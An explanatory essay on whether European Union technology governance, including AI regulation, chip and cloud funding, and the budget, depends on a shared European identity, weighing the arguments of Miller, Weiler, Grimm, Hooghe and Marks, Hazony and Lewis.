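# Whether European technology governance needs a shared European identity

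## What the European Union does in technology, and what a collective identity is

The European Union (EU) has 27 member states and about 450 million people. Its members make part of their law together and pay for some things from a common budget. Technology has become one of its more active policy areas. EU law now regulates artificial intelligence (AI), access to data and the security of products with digital parts, and EU officials also want Europe to own more of the chip plants, data centres and cloud services it relies on. People disagree about how far the EU can take this, in part because they disagree about whether Poles, Spaniards and Finns can govern technology together without first coming to see themselves as one people.

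Whether technology governance needs a shared European identity may depend on whether the EU is writing laws or sharing costs, because it does the two in very different ways.

### Common rules

The European Commission, the Union's executive body, proposes most EU laws. The European Parliament, whose members citizens elect directly, and the Council of the EU, where a minister from each national government sits, must then agree on the text. The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was made this way, as were the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act.

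The Council passes such a law by qualified majority, which requires votes in favour from at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) that together have at least 65% of the EU's population. About 80% of EU legislation passes this way, according to the Council's guide *Qualified majority*. An abstention counts as a vote against. At least four governments must oppose a law to block it, however many people they represent, which limits the power of the biggest states.

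Political scientists call such institutions supranational. Their decisions bind member states, including those that voted against them, whereas an ordinary treaty binds only the states that join it.

Suppose that a new law on AI comes to a vote in 2026, and Germany opposes it while every other member state votes in favour. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025), which sets the population figures for votes that year, puts Germany at 83.5 million inhabitants, 18.47% of the EU total and more than any other member. The law would still pass, with the support of 26 states representing 81.5% of the population, and it would bind German companies and courts exactly as it binds Maltese ones.

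If France and Italy join Germany in voting against a law, it still passes, because three governments are too few to block it. This holds even though the three represent 212 million people and the other 24 states have only 53.2% of the population, well short of the 65% threshold. If any fourth state votes with them or abstains, even Malta, with 574,250 inhabitants, the law fails.

The same ministers then turn to the long-term budget, which they must approve unanimously. Malta alone can block it, even if the other 26 governments, representing 99.9% of the EU's population, want to pass it.

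| Governments voting against | States in favour | Population in favour | Ordinary law | Long-term budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 26 | 81.5% | passes | fails |
| Germany, France, Italy | 24 | 53.2% | passes | fails |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 23 | 53.0% | fails | fails |
| Malta | 26 | 99.9% | passes | fails |
| The 12 most populous states | 15 | 13.7% | fails | fails |

The last row shows why the population condition exists. The fifteen smallest members alone would meet the 55% condition, but they have less than a seventh of the population, so they cannot impose a law on the rest.

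### Common money

The EU plans its spending in a seven-year budget called the multiannual financial framework. The governments must adopt it unanimously. Parliament can then approve or reject it but cannot amend it, according to the Council of the EU. The separate decision on where the revenue comes from also needs unanimity.

A veto by Malta alone is a theoretical example, and any small government that tried one would come under heavy pressure from the other 26. But governments do use vetoes, sometimes to block one decision because they object to another. On 16 November 2020, Poland and Hungary held up the decision on the EU's revenue, although they had no particular quarrel with it (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2021). They objected to a new rule that tied EU money to respect for the rule of law. That rule needed only a qualified majority, which two states could not block, so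 they used their veto on the revenue decision, which required unanimity. This delayed the budget package, but the rule has been in force since January 2021.

The EU's budget is smaller than the quarrels over it suggest. The European Commission's *Fact check on the EU budget* puts annual spending in 2021–2027 at €160–200 billion, which is about the size of the national budget of Poland, a country of 39 million people, or 30% of Germany's budget. The Brussels Times' *EU's long-term two trillion budget in a nutshell* puts the budget for the period at 1.13% of the EU's gross national income (everything its residents earn in a year). About two thirds of the revenue comes from national treasuries, and the rest comes from customs duties, a share of value-added tax and some smaller sources.

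The European Commission has proposed a budget of almost €2 trillion for 2028–2034, or 1.26% of Europe's income. Some reports give 1.16% for the same plan. The lower figure seems to leave out the cost of repaying the EU's pandemic borrowing, since the Parliament's demand of 1.27% also leaves it out and is a 10% increase on the Commission's proposal, according to Wahl (2026) in *Deliberations on the New EU Long-Term Budget*. Whether or not repayment is counted, the Parliament and the Commission differ by about a tenth of a percentage point of Europe's income.

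Governments have so far failed to agree on the EU's seven-year budget. On 21 November 2026 António Costa, who chairs the summits of national leaders, proposed a compromise of €1.78 trillion, about 10% below the Commission's figure according to The Brussels Times' *EUCO President Costa wants to cut EU budget by over €200 billion* (2026). A proportional cut would leave the budget at roughly today's 1.13% of gross national income, but it would now also have to cover repayment of the pandemic debt. The leaders talked for more than twelve hours and broke off on 27 November. Spain and Italy wanted more for farming and poorer regions, while Germany and Sweden wanted a smaller total with more of it for defence and security, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026). They are due to try again on 17 and 18 December. Technology has to compete with these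 claims within whatever total the leaders agree.

With an EU budget of this size, most public money in Europe stays with national governments. This is very probably true of technology spending too, though the overall size of the budget does not prove it for any one field. Even within the EU budget, the Commission manages around 68% jointly with national authorities and spends only around 23% directly.

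The EU's procedures for making rules and spending money overlap somewhat. The Parliament and the Council set up the Digital Europe Programme, which funds things like supercomputing and digital skills, through an ordinary regulation, the same type of law as the AI Act. A majority can therefore shape how the EU spends, but governments must agree unanimously on how much it can spend and where the money comes from. Decisions about where the money comes from can directly affect technology policy. Costa's compromise, for example, includes a levy on large digital companies as a new source of EU revenue. The levy needs every government's consent because it would pay into the common budget, while an EU law restricting what those companies do could pass over the objections of several governments.

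### Technological sovereignty

Money has come to matter more in this field because the EU has adopted technological sovereignty, or digital sovereignty, as an aim, and rules alone cannot achieve it. The term means the capacity to choose, build and control key technologies without depending on foreign suppliers. The European Parliament's *Report on European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (2025), prepared by its industry committee, defines it as the capacity to "design, develop and scale up" the digital technologies that Europe's economy and citizens need. This definition allows for trusted partners outside the EU and a wider spread of suppliers, so it does not mean self-sufficiency, but it adds that Europeans should be able to make their own decisions.

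The usual reason given for the aim is that the EU relies on other countries for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Most of these imports come from the United States. In *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, a policy brief for the Belfer Center at Harvard, Blancato (2026) warns that a supplier's problems or its government can cut Europe off, and that dependence on foreign technology widens Europe's innovation gap with the United States. The 80% figure is better evidence that the dependence is broad than that all of it is dangerous, because it combines very different things. A foreign office program, for example, is easier to replace than a foreign chip. The aim gained force after September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's weak competitiveness.

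In June 2026 the Commission answered with a Technological Sovereignty Package. It contains two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, along with a strategy for open-source software and a plan for digital technology in the energy sector. The sums attached to it are an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud services, AI and "gigafactories" (very large AI computing centres). Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) calls most of these sums mobilisation targets, meaning money the Commission hopes to attract rather than money it has. If the proposals take the same path as the first Chips Act, a qualified majority can turn them into law. Any EU money for them will depend on the budget that the leaders could not agree on in November.

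Paying for a European chip industry also differs in kind from regulating AI. A common rule sets the same conditions for companies in every country, and the companies bear much of the cost. Taxpayers in 27 countries would contribute to a chip plant, but the country where it was built would get the jobs, and the others would have to trust that they could buy its chips in a shortage. People who use the word sovereignty here often don't say whose sovereignty they mean. If they mean Europe's, Finns must in some sense regard a factory in Saxony as theirs.

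### Collective identity and demos

A collective identity is a shared understanding among the members of a group that they are a "we" with obligations to one another. The obligations matter as much as the "we". Citizens of one country generally think that they owe each other something, even when they argue bitterly about how much, whereas people who share a blood type owe each other nothing for it.

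Writers on Europe distinguish civic identity, an attachment to shared institutions and rights such as a constitution, a parliament or the freedom to live and work anywhere in the Union, from cultural identity, an attachment to shared history, customs or religion. In practice, both nations and individuals mix the two. The difference matters for the EU because newcomers can take up a civic identity by taking part, while a cultural identity comes mostly from upbringing. Anyone who thinks Europe needs a cultural identity is therefore asking for something much harder to bring about than a civic one.

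A demos, from the Greek word for the people, is a people that regards itself as entitled to govern itself by common decisions. The speakers of a language or the followers of a church may have a strong collective identity without being a demos, since they may have no wish to pass laws together. Europeans already elect a common parliament and live under its laws, but that does not establish whether they regard themselves as a demos.

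A person's feeling of being European is different from a group's readiness to act and pay together. The two are easily confused, and much of the disagreement about Europe depends on the distinction. Suppose a Portuguese engineer who studied in Kraków and married a Dane tells pollsters that she feels European. We cannot tell from her answer whether Portuguese voters would accept higher taxes to fund a data centre in Poland, or tolerate an AI law that their own government had voted against. Such readiness has to be mutual, since few people will keep paying for strangers who they suspect would not do the same for them. Many people in a country could feel European and still resent the money it sends to Brussels. People who never think about Europe may also obey its laws without complaint, because the laws seem sensible or because they have not noticed where the laws come from.

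### The question in two parts

Someone may reasonably think that the EU can make common rules for technology without a collective identity but needs one to spend in common. The EU already passes common rules over the objections of national governments, and those governments apply them. Common spending visibly takes money from some countries and gives it to others.

The voting rules make the comparison harder, however. Budget agreements need unanimity, and 27 governments with different interests would often fail to agree unanimously on anything expensive, even if their citizens were willing to pay for one another. Common laws on AI would also be much rarer if they needed the support of all 27. Either a lack of shared identity or the difference in voting procedure could therefore explain why the EU makes many rules but has a small budget.

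There are four answers in the debate, and some people hold more than one. Some think a shared identity must come first, because people accept being outvoted, and pay for strangers, only when they already think of themselves as one people. Others think it cannot be imposed, because national loyalties grew over generations and an identity designed by officials will leave people indifferent or turn them against European integration. Others think the EU does not need one, because several peoples can govern together on the basis of common interests, fair procedures and good results. Others expect a shared identity to develop once people have lived under the same institutions, and benefited from them, for long enough to feel that they belong together.

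## The view that common government needs a common identity first

People who think that Europeans must become a "we" before they can govern much together usually reason in four steps:

1. Common decisions create losers. Some governments lose the vote, and some countries pay in more than they get back.
2. Losers obey and pay only if they see the winners as their own people.
3. Europeans do not yet see one another that way.
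4. Ambitious common policy will therefore stall.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, and the third is largely a matter for surveys. Most of the disagreement is about the second. Political scientists call the willingness to accept defeat losers' consent. The usual example is a party that loses an election and goes into opposition instead of taking to the streets. The second step extends this idea to money, but one part of the claim could be true without the other. A German company that obeys an AI law Germany voted against is accepting a defeat, while a Finn who helps pay for a chip plant in Saxony is taking a risk on other people.

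### Paying for strangers

*On Nationality* (1995), by the British philosopher David Miller, makes the best-known case that redistribution needs a shared national identity. A welfare state supports people who will never pay back what they receive, such as someone born with a severe disability. Self-interest can explain why people buy insurance together, but Miller did not think it could explain this support. He argued that compatriots have obligations to one another before they set up any scheme, and that the welfare state puts those obligations into practice. A year earlier, he had argued that a political community cannot last unless its members trust one another, that such trust "depends on communal ties", and that no other tie suits the purpose as well as nationality. He defined a nation as a community that shares beliefs and commitments, has a history, acts together, belongs to a particular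 territory and has its own public culture, and he doubted that the EU could become one.

Føllesdal, in *The Future Soul of Europe*, disagrees with Miller but explains why trust should matter. Some people pay their share whatever others do, while free riders would rather let everyone else pay. A third group will pay if they are confident that most others will, and will stop if they suspect cheating. Suspicion alone can therefore damage a scheme that depends on this third group, even if nobody has cheated.

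Whether trust is enough to make countries cooperate depends on what each gains by holding back while the other pays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Finland and Spain can each pay into a joint chip plant. If both pay, each ends up with a benefit worth 3. If neither pays, each keeps its money, worth 1. If only one pays, it gets 0, while the other gets some of the benefit for free and ends up with 2. Finland does better by paying if Spain pays (3 against 2) and by holding back if Spain holds back (1 against 0), so it should pay only if it thinks Spain is more likely than not to pay. If the 2 were a 4, Finland would do better by holding back whatever Spain did, so it would pay only if there were a penalty for not paying, however much it trusted Spain.

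A shared identity could make Finns more confident that Spain will pay its share, or make them care about what Spaniards get. But an audit, a record of past payments, or a court that can order Spain to pay could also make them more confident. Føllesdal agrees with Miller that redistribution needs trust, but he objects that Miller settles on nationality as the source of that trust by ruling out alternatives, and doesn't rule out enough of them.

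Miller's view of Britain makes his pessimism about Europe harder to defend. He counts Britain as one nation that includes the Scots, the Welsh and the Northern Irish. If several peoples can share enough to run a welfare state, then variety is not in itself an obstacle for Europe. Miller could reply that the British have lived under one parliament for a long time and Europeans have not. That seems fair, although it suggests that the common government may have come before the common identity.

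### Obeying strangers

The argument about obedience draws most on a German court ruling. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 created the European Union and set a course for the euro. A former senior official of the European Community complained that the treaty made the German vote meaningless by moving parliament's powers to Brussels. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (1993) rejected the complaint and upheld the treaty, but people have argued about its reasoning ever since. The court held that the treaty sets up an association of sovereign states, not a state based on one European people. It concluded that the peoples of the member states must therefore supply the Union's democratic legitimacy through their national parliaments, with the European Parliament in a supplementary role, and that the German parliament must keep substantial functions and powers.

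The judges wrote that a people forms and expresses a political will out of what unites it "spiritually, socially and politically" (Wiegandt's translation, in *Germany's International Integration*, 1995). Wiegandt takes this to mean that Europeans are not yet alike enough to be such a people. The passage could be read as a promise that a European electorate could confer legitimacy once Europeans had grown more alike, but most German scholars read it as a polite way of saying that this won't happen soon.

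Weiler (1995), a critic of the underlying theory, gives the fullest statement of it in *The State "über alles"*. He assembled what he called the No Demos thesis from the judgment and from the writings of Paul Kirchhof, the judge widely thought to have been the judgment's main architect. He asks readers to imagine that Germany absorbs Denmark and gives the Danes full representation in the German parliament. The Danes would be outraged, and not only because they would always be a minority, since the same may be true of the German Greens. On this theory, majority rule is legitimate only "when Danes rule Danes", so votes in the Council or the European Parliament would be no more legitimate for the Danes than votes in the German parliament.

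The example mixes two grievances. The Greens could win over more voters, and have since governed Germany in coalition, whereas Danes in a German parliament could never become the majority. No country is in the Danes' position in the Council. Even Germany cannot pass or block a law alone, and a government that loses a vote on AI rules this year may win one on data rules the next. Losers who have a fair chance next time have a reason to accept defeat even if they don't feel related to the winners.

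In his summary, Weiler also writes that a minority in a demos "will/should" accept the decision of the majority, which combines a prediction about behaviour with a principle about who has the right to rule. Someone could agree that Danes obey European laws every day and still believe that other Europeans have no right to make laws for them. The claim that common policy will stall is a prediction, so only "will" supports it. Weiler himself points out that public acceptance and the right to rule do not always go together, since some undemocratic governments have been widely accepted and some democratic ones have lost that acceptance.

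He mainly accuses the court of inconsistency. If majority decisions are legitimate only within a single people, much of what the European Community was already doing in 1993 was illegitimate, yet the judges approved it. The theory would allow states to cooperate on well-defined subjects through treaties they could leave. The Community had long since gone beyond that, and the Single European Act of 1986 had brought back majority voting.

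Dieter Grimm, a judge of the same court who did not hear the case, gave the argument a more practical basis in *Does Europe Need a Constitution?* (1995), writing that Europe lacks common media, parties and language. Føllesdal explains that without a shared public debate, the majority has little chance to hear how a decision will affect the minority, and voting can become tyranny. Hwang, in *Konstitutionalisierung jenseits der Demokratie*, reports that Grimm questioned the idea of a European constitution because there is no European people, and that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas replied that democracy does not need a people that exists before politics. When governments drafted a constitution anyway, Grimm wrote in *Integration durch Verfassung* (2004) that they could have made every necessary reform by amending the treaties.

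Grimm's obstacles are easier to imagine overcoming than Miller's. Parties can merge, media can change, and machine translation has made foreign newspapers much easier to read, though not necessarily more appealing. Grimm's complaint also fits technology law rather well. A Polish voter who dislikes a clause in the AI Act has no European party to punish for it and will probably never hear the case a Spanish minister made in its favour. But a lack of shared debate is different from a lack of kinship, and fixing one would not necessarily fix the other.

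### Once voters take an interest

For decades most Europeans let their leaders pursue European integration without paying it much attention. *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (Hooghe and Marks, 2009) argues that this "permissive consensus" has given way to a "constraining dissensus", in which leaders who make a deal in Brussels must worry about elections and referendums at home. From January 1990 to January 2007, nine of the fifteen older member states held a total of seventeen referendums on Europe. Hooghe and Marks think referendums suit identity politics because voters face the issue directly, with less guidance from the party they normally support. In 2005 French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution that Grimm had thought unnecessary.

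Hooghe and Marks call their theory postfunctionalism because it breaks with earlier theories that explained integration mainly by its benefits. They accept that integration has benefits, but they think preferences about who should govern also depend on who gains and on identity. They think identity matters most when an issue moves from negotiations among officials and lobbyists into mass politics.

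In Hooghe and Marks's *A postfunctionalist theory of multilevel governance* (2020), the decisive factor appears to be whether citizens see their identities as multiple or exclusive. Someone who feels only Dutch and regards Brussels as foreign rule will resist, while someone who feels Dutch and also something else may not. This requires much less than Miller or Kirchhof does. Enough Europeans would have to hold their national identity in a way that leaves room for a wider government, but they would not have to regard one another as one people.

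The theory also predicts less trouble for technology rules than one might expect. Few voters have an opinion on how a company should document a high-risk AI system, and officials tend to settle such questions. But rules can stir up national feeling even when little European money is involved. Weiler's examples from the 1990s include the British pint and abortion in Ireland. So a European rule about how police may use facial recognition, or what children may see online, may be a better test of the argument than most of the AI Act.

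The prediction that integration will stall has not held up very well. Hodson and Puetter (2019) point out that integration has intensified since Maastricht, which is hard to reconcile with a constraining dissensus. They attribute the intensification to mainstream governing parties, which found ways around the new conflicts. Hooghe and Marks could answer that leaders who have to bypass their voters are already constrained. That may be so, but it is a weaker claim than the prediction that policy will stall.

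### Today's advocates

The current version of the argument is more about feeling than courts, and it explicitly includes technology. Lorenzo Marsili, an Italian philosopher and activist, wrote in the Guardian in February 2025 that nothing will change in technology, among other fields, without European patriotism. After Donald Trump's threats to seize Greenland, de Natris (2026) wrote in *The horn must blow the clarion call again* that Europe needs constitutional, economic and military reforms, and that these will demand sacrifices people make only if, like Føllesdal's third group, they expect others to do the same.

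ECFR's *A tribe of tribes*, an essay from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, starts from psychology. People need to belong, nationalists offer them belonging, and the EU offers a flag, an anthem, a currency and student exchanges, which cannot create an identity on their own. A "we" that moves people implies a "them", and Vladimir Putin and, in a different way, the Trump administration have now supplied one. (Whether outside threats really raise identification with Europe is a question for evidence that comes later.)

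A group needs a boundary, since a "we" that included everyone would not help decide who pays. The ECFR essay argues that a group also needs outsiders who are fundamentally different, and a story of threat or joint effort. Hooghe and Marks caution against assuming this, citing the psychologist Marilynn Brewer, who describes the link between attachment to one's own group and hostility to others as "progressive and contingent rather than necessary and inevitable". Defining Europe against hostile outsiders would also fit poorly with the European Parliament's idea of technological sovereignty, which leaves room for trusted partners outside the EU.

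Other advocates want a gentler attachment to Europe. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europatriotism* repeats the historian Ernest Renan's remark that a customs union is not a fatherland, but asks for a light affection for Europe without the sacrifices that nationalists demand. This is more attractive and more likely, but it is of doubtful use for this argument because the second step is about sacrifice, and a Dutch voter may feel affection for Europe and still not want to pay for a Portuguese data centre.

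The ECFR essay also criticises the EU, awkwardly for its own argument, for often seeming a distant bureaucracy, "regulating, financing, functioning" without becoming a story people feel part of. If so, the EU can regulate and finance at some level without a shared identity, which leaves the question of how far it can go without one.

### The steps applied to rules

The losers from a common rule are rarely a whole country. The costs of the AI Act fall on companies that build or use certain systems, so a German start-up and a Spanish one both bear them, and both may gain from having one set of rules. Few Germans will hear about it if their government loses a vote in the Council.

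People who are outvoted can obey EU law without seeing the majority as their own people. National regulators and courts apply that law, and a company in Munich that ignores it risks a fine. Much of the obedience to EU law is probably obedience to the national state that applies it, whether Germany or Malta. This is close to what Germany's Constitutional Court held in 1993, when it placed the source of legitimacy in the national parliaments. Defenders of the identity-first view can reply that the EU therefore depends on people's loyalty to their own states, and that this loyalty will support only so much common government. They may be right, but in that case common rules need strong national identities and a willingness to share power, and a European identity is only one way to create that willingness.

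As for stalling, the EU has been most productive where governments decide by majority vote, as they do for most EU laws, including the AI Act. The Danish example applies most directly to these decisions because governments can be outvoted. But the record will look better than it should if officials drop proposals that would offend national feeling before anyone votes on them.

### The steps applied to money

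Common spending has easily identified losers, the countries that pay in more than they receive. The EU's long-term budget needs unanimity, so no government can be outvoted on it. The main political risk is at home, where a finance minister has to explain to voters why their money is going abroad. Once governments have agreed, the payments are legally binding, which mostly removes the problem of free riders. Trust matters earlier, when governments decide whether to have a common fund and how large it should be.

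The euro crisis is the best example here in support of the identity argument. Hooghe and Marks (2019), in *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century*, describe how nationalist parties and tabloids turned a financial emergency into a contest among nations. Identity made it hard to share money, and with no prospect of a fiscal union, governments treated the crisis largely as a matter of regulation and left much of it to bodies that do not answer to majorities, such as the European Central Bank. The response was partial and late, and it cost both the north and the south more than necessary.

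The same article also explains these events by bargaining power. Northern governments had the stronger position and used it to keep their own short-term costs down, as governments acting only on financial interest would. Hooghe and Marks regard the explanations as complementary. The failed budget summit of November 2026 is just as hard to interpret. The split between Spain and Italy on one side and Germany and Sweden on the other could reflect a lack of solidarity or ordinary haggling, which also happens within countries that have a shared identity. Bavaria complains loudly about what it pays to poorer German states, but it does pay, and Miller would say that shared national identity is the reason.

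The argument seems much stronger against a European welfare state than against a European chip fund, because far less money is at stake in the fund. Hooghe and Marks observe, in a footnote to the 2009 article, that redistribution is highest, at up to around a third of gross domestic product, in Scandinavia and other small, relatively homogeneous societies, and that more varied communities seem to have a lower ceiling. These countries differ from others in many ways, so the pattern does not show that sameness causes generosity. Even if it does, the larger EU budget that the Commission has proposed is only around a twenty-fifth of the Scandinavian figure as a share of GDP, and only part of it redistributes anything. A steep rise in European spending on chips and computing would still leave the EU far below the level of redistribution that only national feeling has been known to sustain.

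### From "helps" to "necessary"

Most of the evidence so far shows that a shared identity makes it easier to accept losses. To conclude that ambitious policy will stall without one, we would also need evidence that nothing else can have the same effect. De Natris's essay shows how easy it is to move from the first claim to the second. De Natris writes that voluntary sacrifice and shared expectations "would help tremendously", and then, with a justified hedge, that the reforms "will probably require" a strong shared identity. Some of the examples also suggest that other things can make people willing to contribute. Britain could borrow enormous sums to fight France because its elites expected the state to repay them, and they expected this because property rights had become increasingly secure since 1688. They were trusting an institution, which a lender in Amsterdam could also have done without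 sharing their identity.

People who hold the stronger view can reply, and their best support comes from Hooghe and Marks. Governments can write an agreement on oil tanker safety quite precisely, but not one to govern a whole economy, because nobody knows what problems will turn up. The less an agreement specifies, the more its members must rely on each other to act in its spirit, and the harder it is to tell whether a partner is cheating or has merely understood the deal differently. Courts and audits work well for precise agreements, but partners in an open-ended one need some confidence in each other's motives, which common norms help to supply.

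This reply does not divide the field neatly into rules and money, since a one-off contribution to a supercomputer, with a fixed price and share of computing time for each country, is a precise agreement, while the power to regulate AI as it develops is open-ended but costs the common budget very little. But the hardest cases probably do involve money. Suppose that the Union pays for the chip plant in Saxony under a contract that sends a fifth of the output to Finland and Portugal, and that a few years later a severe shortage leaves German car factories idle. A court could order Germany to deliver, some months later. Whether a German government facing an election would deliver at once depends on what German voters think they owe to Finns. If Finns doubt that it would, they have good reason not to pay for the plant in the first place.

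People who accept this view disagree about what to do. Marsili, de Natris and the ECFR essay conclude that Europe should start building the identity it lacks. Kirchhof's side of the German debate started from much the same premise but concluded that the EU should take on less, and its firmest members did not want a European people to emerge at all.

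## The view that a European identity cannot be imposed

Many people with otherwise different views object to officials building a European identity. Some want the EU to hand powers back to national governments. Others admire the EU and want it to remain a union of separate peoples, or worry about whom an official European identity would shut out. Someone could hold any of these views and still favour a common AI law or a common chip fund, so the claim that identity "cannot be imposed" does not by itself rule out shared technology governance.

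### Coerced, taught or offered

A government coerces people into an identity when it punishes them for keeping their old one, for example by shaming a child who speaks Breton at school. It teaches an identity when it puts a national story into textbooks, which pupils can hardly avoid reading but may privately disbelieve. It offers an identity when it designs a flag or pays for students to live abroad, and lets people respond as they like.

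If imposing an identity means coercing people, the EU does not and could not impose one. Its treaties do not let it harmonise what national schools teach, and it has no army to conscript people into. It mostly promotes a European identity through things people can choose to take up. The European Parliament's museum in Brussels, the House of European History, comes closer to teaching, but nobody has to visit.

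"Cannot" is ambiguous too. It may mean that the attempt would fail, or that officials have no right to make it. It is hard to object on principle to offering people an identity, but they may feel little attachment to it. Coercion might create that attachment after a few generations, but hardly anyone now defends the methods. So the best case against building a European identity is probably that the effective methods are unacceptable and the others are weak. How weak they are depends on how far EU programmes change what people feel.

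### Nations and empires

The Israeli philosopher Yoram Hazony (2016), in *Nationalism and the Future of Western Freedom*, contrasts two kinds of political order. In one, independent nations each follow their own traditions, as Norway, Japan and Switzerland do today. In the other, a supranational authority makes and maintains one regime of law for many peoples. His ancient examples of the second kind are Egypt and Babylon, and he thinks much of the EU's leadership shares that vision. He grants that the old empires stopped wars over huge areas and fed millions of people. The Hebrew prophets still opposed them, and wanted a state whose rulers came from the people they ruled.

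Hazony's book *The Virtue of Nationalism* (2018) explains why he expects distant rulers to fail. According to *Mending Walls*, a sympathetic review by DeMuth (2018), Hazony thinks that families, congregations and nations depend on mutual loyalty, which people mostly inherit and then learn by practice. Members contribute routinely and make large sacrifices when they have to. In his view, loyalty to an empire is loyalty to an abstraction and gives way in hard times. Hudson Institute's *The Virtue of Nationalism, by Yoram Hazony* reports that he has the same doubt about states founded only on law and principles. If he is right, a civic European identity would not be enough.

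DeMuth's definition of a nation is too loose to support this argument. He defines a nation as a people or group of peoples that are united, or could be, around a shared history, language or religion, so that they can act together for defence and other large undertakings. Race does not matter, and outsiders can join. Europeans share a good deal of history and, until recently, shared a religion, so the definition does not rule out Poles and Portuguese becoming a nation one day. DeMuth also writes that the tribes that formed nations often did so under duress, against common enemies. The ECFR essay expresses the hope that Vladimir Putin will have roughly this effect on Europe.

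Hazony could answer that tribes have to unite by themselves and that the European Commission cannot do it for them. But The National Interest's *Who's Afraid of Nationalism?* points out that he describes the Welsh as a tribe the English "adopted", when England conquered Wales. Most nations formed through some mixture of agreement and force, so it is hard to claim that only empires are built by conquest.

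The word "empire" suits the EU badly because, unlike Babylon, the EU has a procedure for leaving. Comment's *Why Do the Nations Rage* observes that Britain never lost its independence, because it was able to leave. Hazony's position is more of a forecast. Burns's *Chosen Nations* reports that he sees the EU as an American protectorate and expects that Germany would dominate the continent if American troops went home. His point about loyalty does not depend on the imperial history, but without that history it is much the same as Miller's.

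### Indispensable firms instead of sovereignty

*The Grand Delusion*, a report by Norman Lewis (2026), is the fullest recent statement of the sovereigntist argument about technology. MCC Brussels, the think tank that published it in June 2026, depended on Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary, which had spent years in conflict with the EU. That government gave the think tank's parent foundation, the Mathias Corvinus Collegium, shares in an oil company and a drug maker worth an estimated €1.5 billion, according to DeSmog's *Mathias Corvinus Collegium*. The foundation supplied 99% of the think tank's funding, according to HVG's *Új gazdatestet keres Orbán és a Patrióták kedvenc agytrösztje, az MCC Brussels* (2026), and gave it more than €6.3 million in 2024. Orbán's political director chaired the foundation's trustees.

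In June the EU's lobby register suspended MCC Brussels. According to Átlátszó's *Friends of Orban*, the register's rules required the office to share one entry with its parent, but MCC called the decision politically motivated. Hungary's new government then dissolved the foundation, and the Brussels office ran out of money (Zsiros, 2026, *Orbán-backed Brussels think tank MCC Brussels to close after funding cut*). The office's director, Frank Furedi, had told DeSmog that he kept "complete independence" over what it published. The funding is a good reason to check what Lewis leaves out, but his argument has to be judged on its merits.

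Lewis calls European digital sovereignty a delusion on three grounds. The EU is not sovereign, because it has no demos, no monopoly on coercion and no independent power to tax. No country is digitally sovereign, since the United States relies on Taiwan for the most advanced chips and China cannot buy the machines that make them. And EU rules have burdened the small European firms that might have rivaled the American giants.

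Lewis's first two arguments conflict. The United States has a demos, an army and a tax service, yet on his account it still lacks digital sovereignty, so the lack of a demos cannot be what prevents the EU from achieving it. The first argument also relies on a strict definition of sovereignty as absolute power, which goes back to the sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin. EU politicians rarely use the word so strictly. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) notes that scholars have called digital sovereignty "increasingly vague", a fair but separate criticism. The European Parliament defines it as a capacity to develop and scale up technologies with room for trusted partners, which is close to the "agency" that Lewis recommends instead.

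Lewis proposes instead that Europe cultivate firms that nobody else can do without. His model is ASML, a Dutch company that makes the only machines capable of printing the most advanced chips, using extreme ultraviolet light. It began in 1984 as a joint venture with fewer than 50 employees, working in a leaky shed. It committed to this technique in the late 1990s, before anyone knew whether the physics would work, and took about twenty years to build production machines. The mirrors come from Zeiss and the lasers from TRUMPF, both German companies. In 2012 its customers Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought about 23% of the company for €3.85 billion and put another €1.38 billion into its research.

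This is a problem for the view that joint technology needs a shared identity. An American, a Taiwanese and a Korean company paid for a Dutch machine with German parts, and shares and contracts gave them all the assurance they needed. However, Lewis chose an example that was already known to have succeeded. A fair test would also count the European firms that governments left alone and that disappeared. The other successes he cites had public money. By his own account, the Flemish government founded the chip research centre IMEC, the Danish government created a market for wind turbines, and Airbus had enormous state support. His underlying claim is that governments should create conditions and let competition choose the firms. A European institution could do that as well as a national one.

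Lewis's evidence against Brussels sometimes supports the opposite conclusion. His main warning about digital sovereignty is Minitel, the French online network of the 1980s. France Telecom earned so much from it that it had reason to delay the open internet, and in 1999 France had 5.7 million internet users against Germany's 12.3 million. But Minitel was a national project, and nobody doubts that France has a demos. In telecommunications, Lewis says that national governments were the bottleneck. The EU pushed through the end of their monopolies, and by 2000 average call prices had fallen by 40–50%. Lewis thinks the sector went wrong later because governments blamed Brussels for the change and never defended it to their voters. That seems a reasonable criticism of the governments.

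ASML also shows what a firm cannot do for itself. The US used the company's position to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and it settled this with the Dutch government alone. Lewis blames the EU for having no way to use ASML as leverage of its own. But if the EU had one, someone in Europe would decide when a Dutch company stops selling, and the Dutch would take most of the retaliation for a policy that benefits everyone else. The identity-first argument is about this kind of loss, so Lewis's criticism leads back to that argument.

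### Several peoples, on purpose

The pluralists also doubt that Europe has a single people, but they welcome this. Weiler's 1995 paper describes the No Demos thesis, which treats the lack of a single people as a problem, but much of the same paper develops an alternative. He stresses that the treaties speak of an ever closer union among the *peoples* of Europe, in the plural. A Dane can belong to the Danish people through language and culture, and also to a European public whose members share only values, rights and duties, without either membership replacing the other.

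In later essays, Weiler called the principle behind this "constitutional tolerance". Europeans accept laws from a majority that is not their own people, which is unusual, and they keep doing so although they could leave. Weiler finds this tolerance admirable, and it would disappear if Europeans merged into one nation. He therefore sees being ruled by others, which the Danes complained about, as the best thing about the arrangement. But he had criticized his opponents for confusing what people will accept with what they should accept, and his own argument is almost entirely about what they should accept. It gives Danes a reason to be proud of putting up with an EU law, but it does not show how long they will do so.

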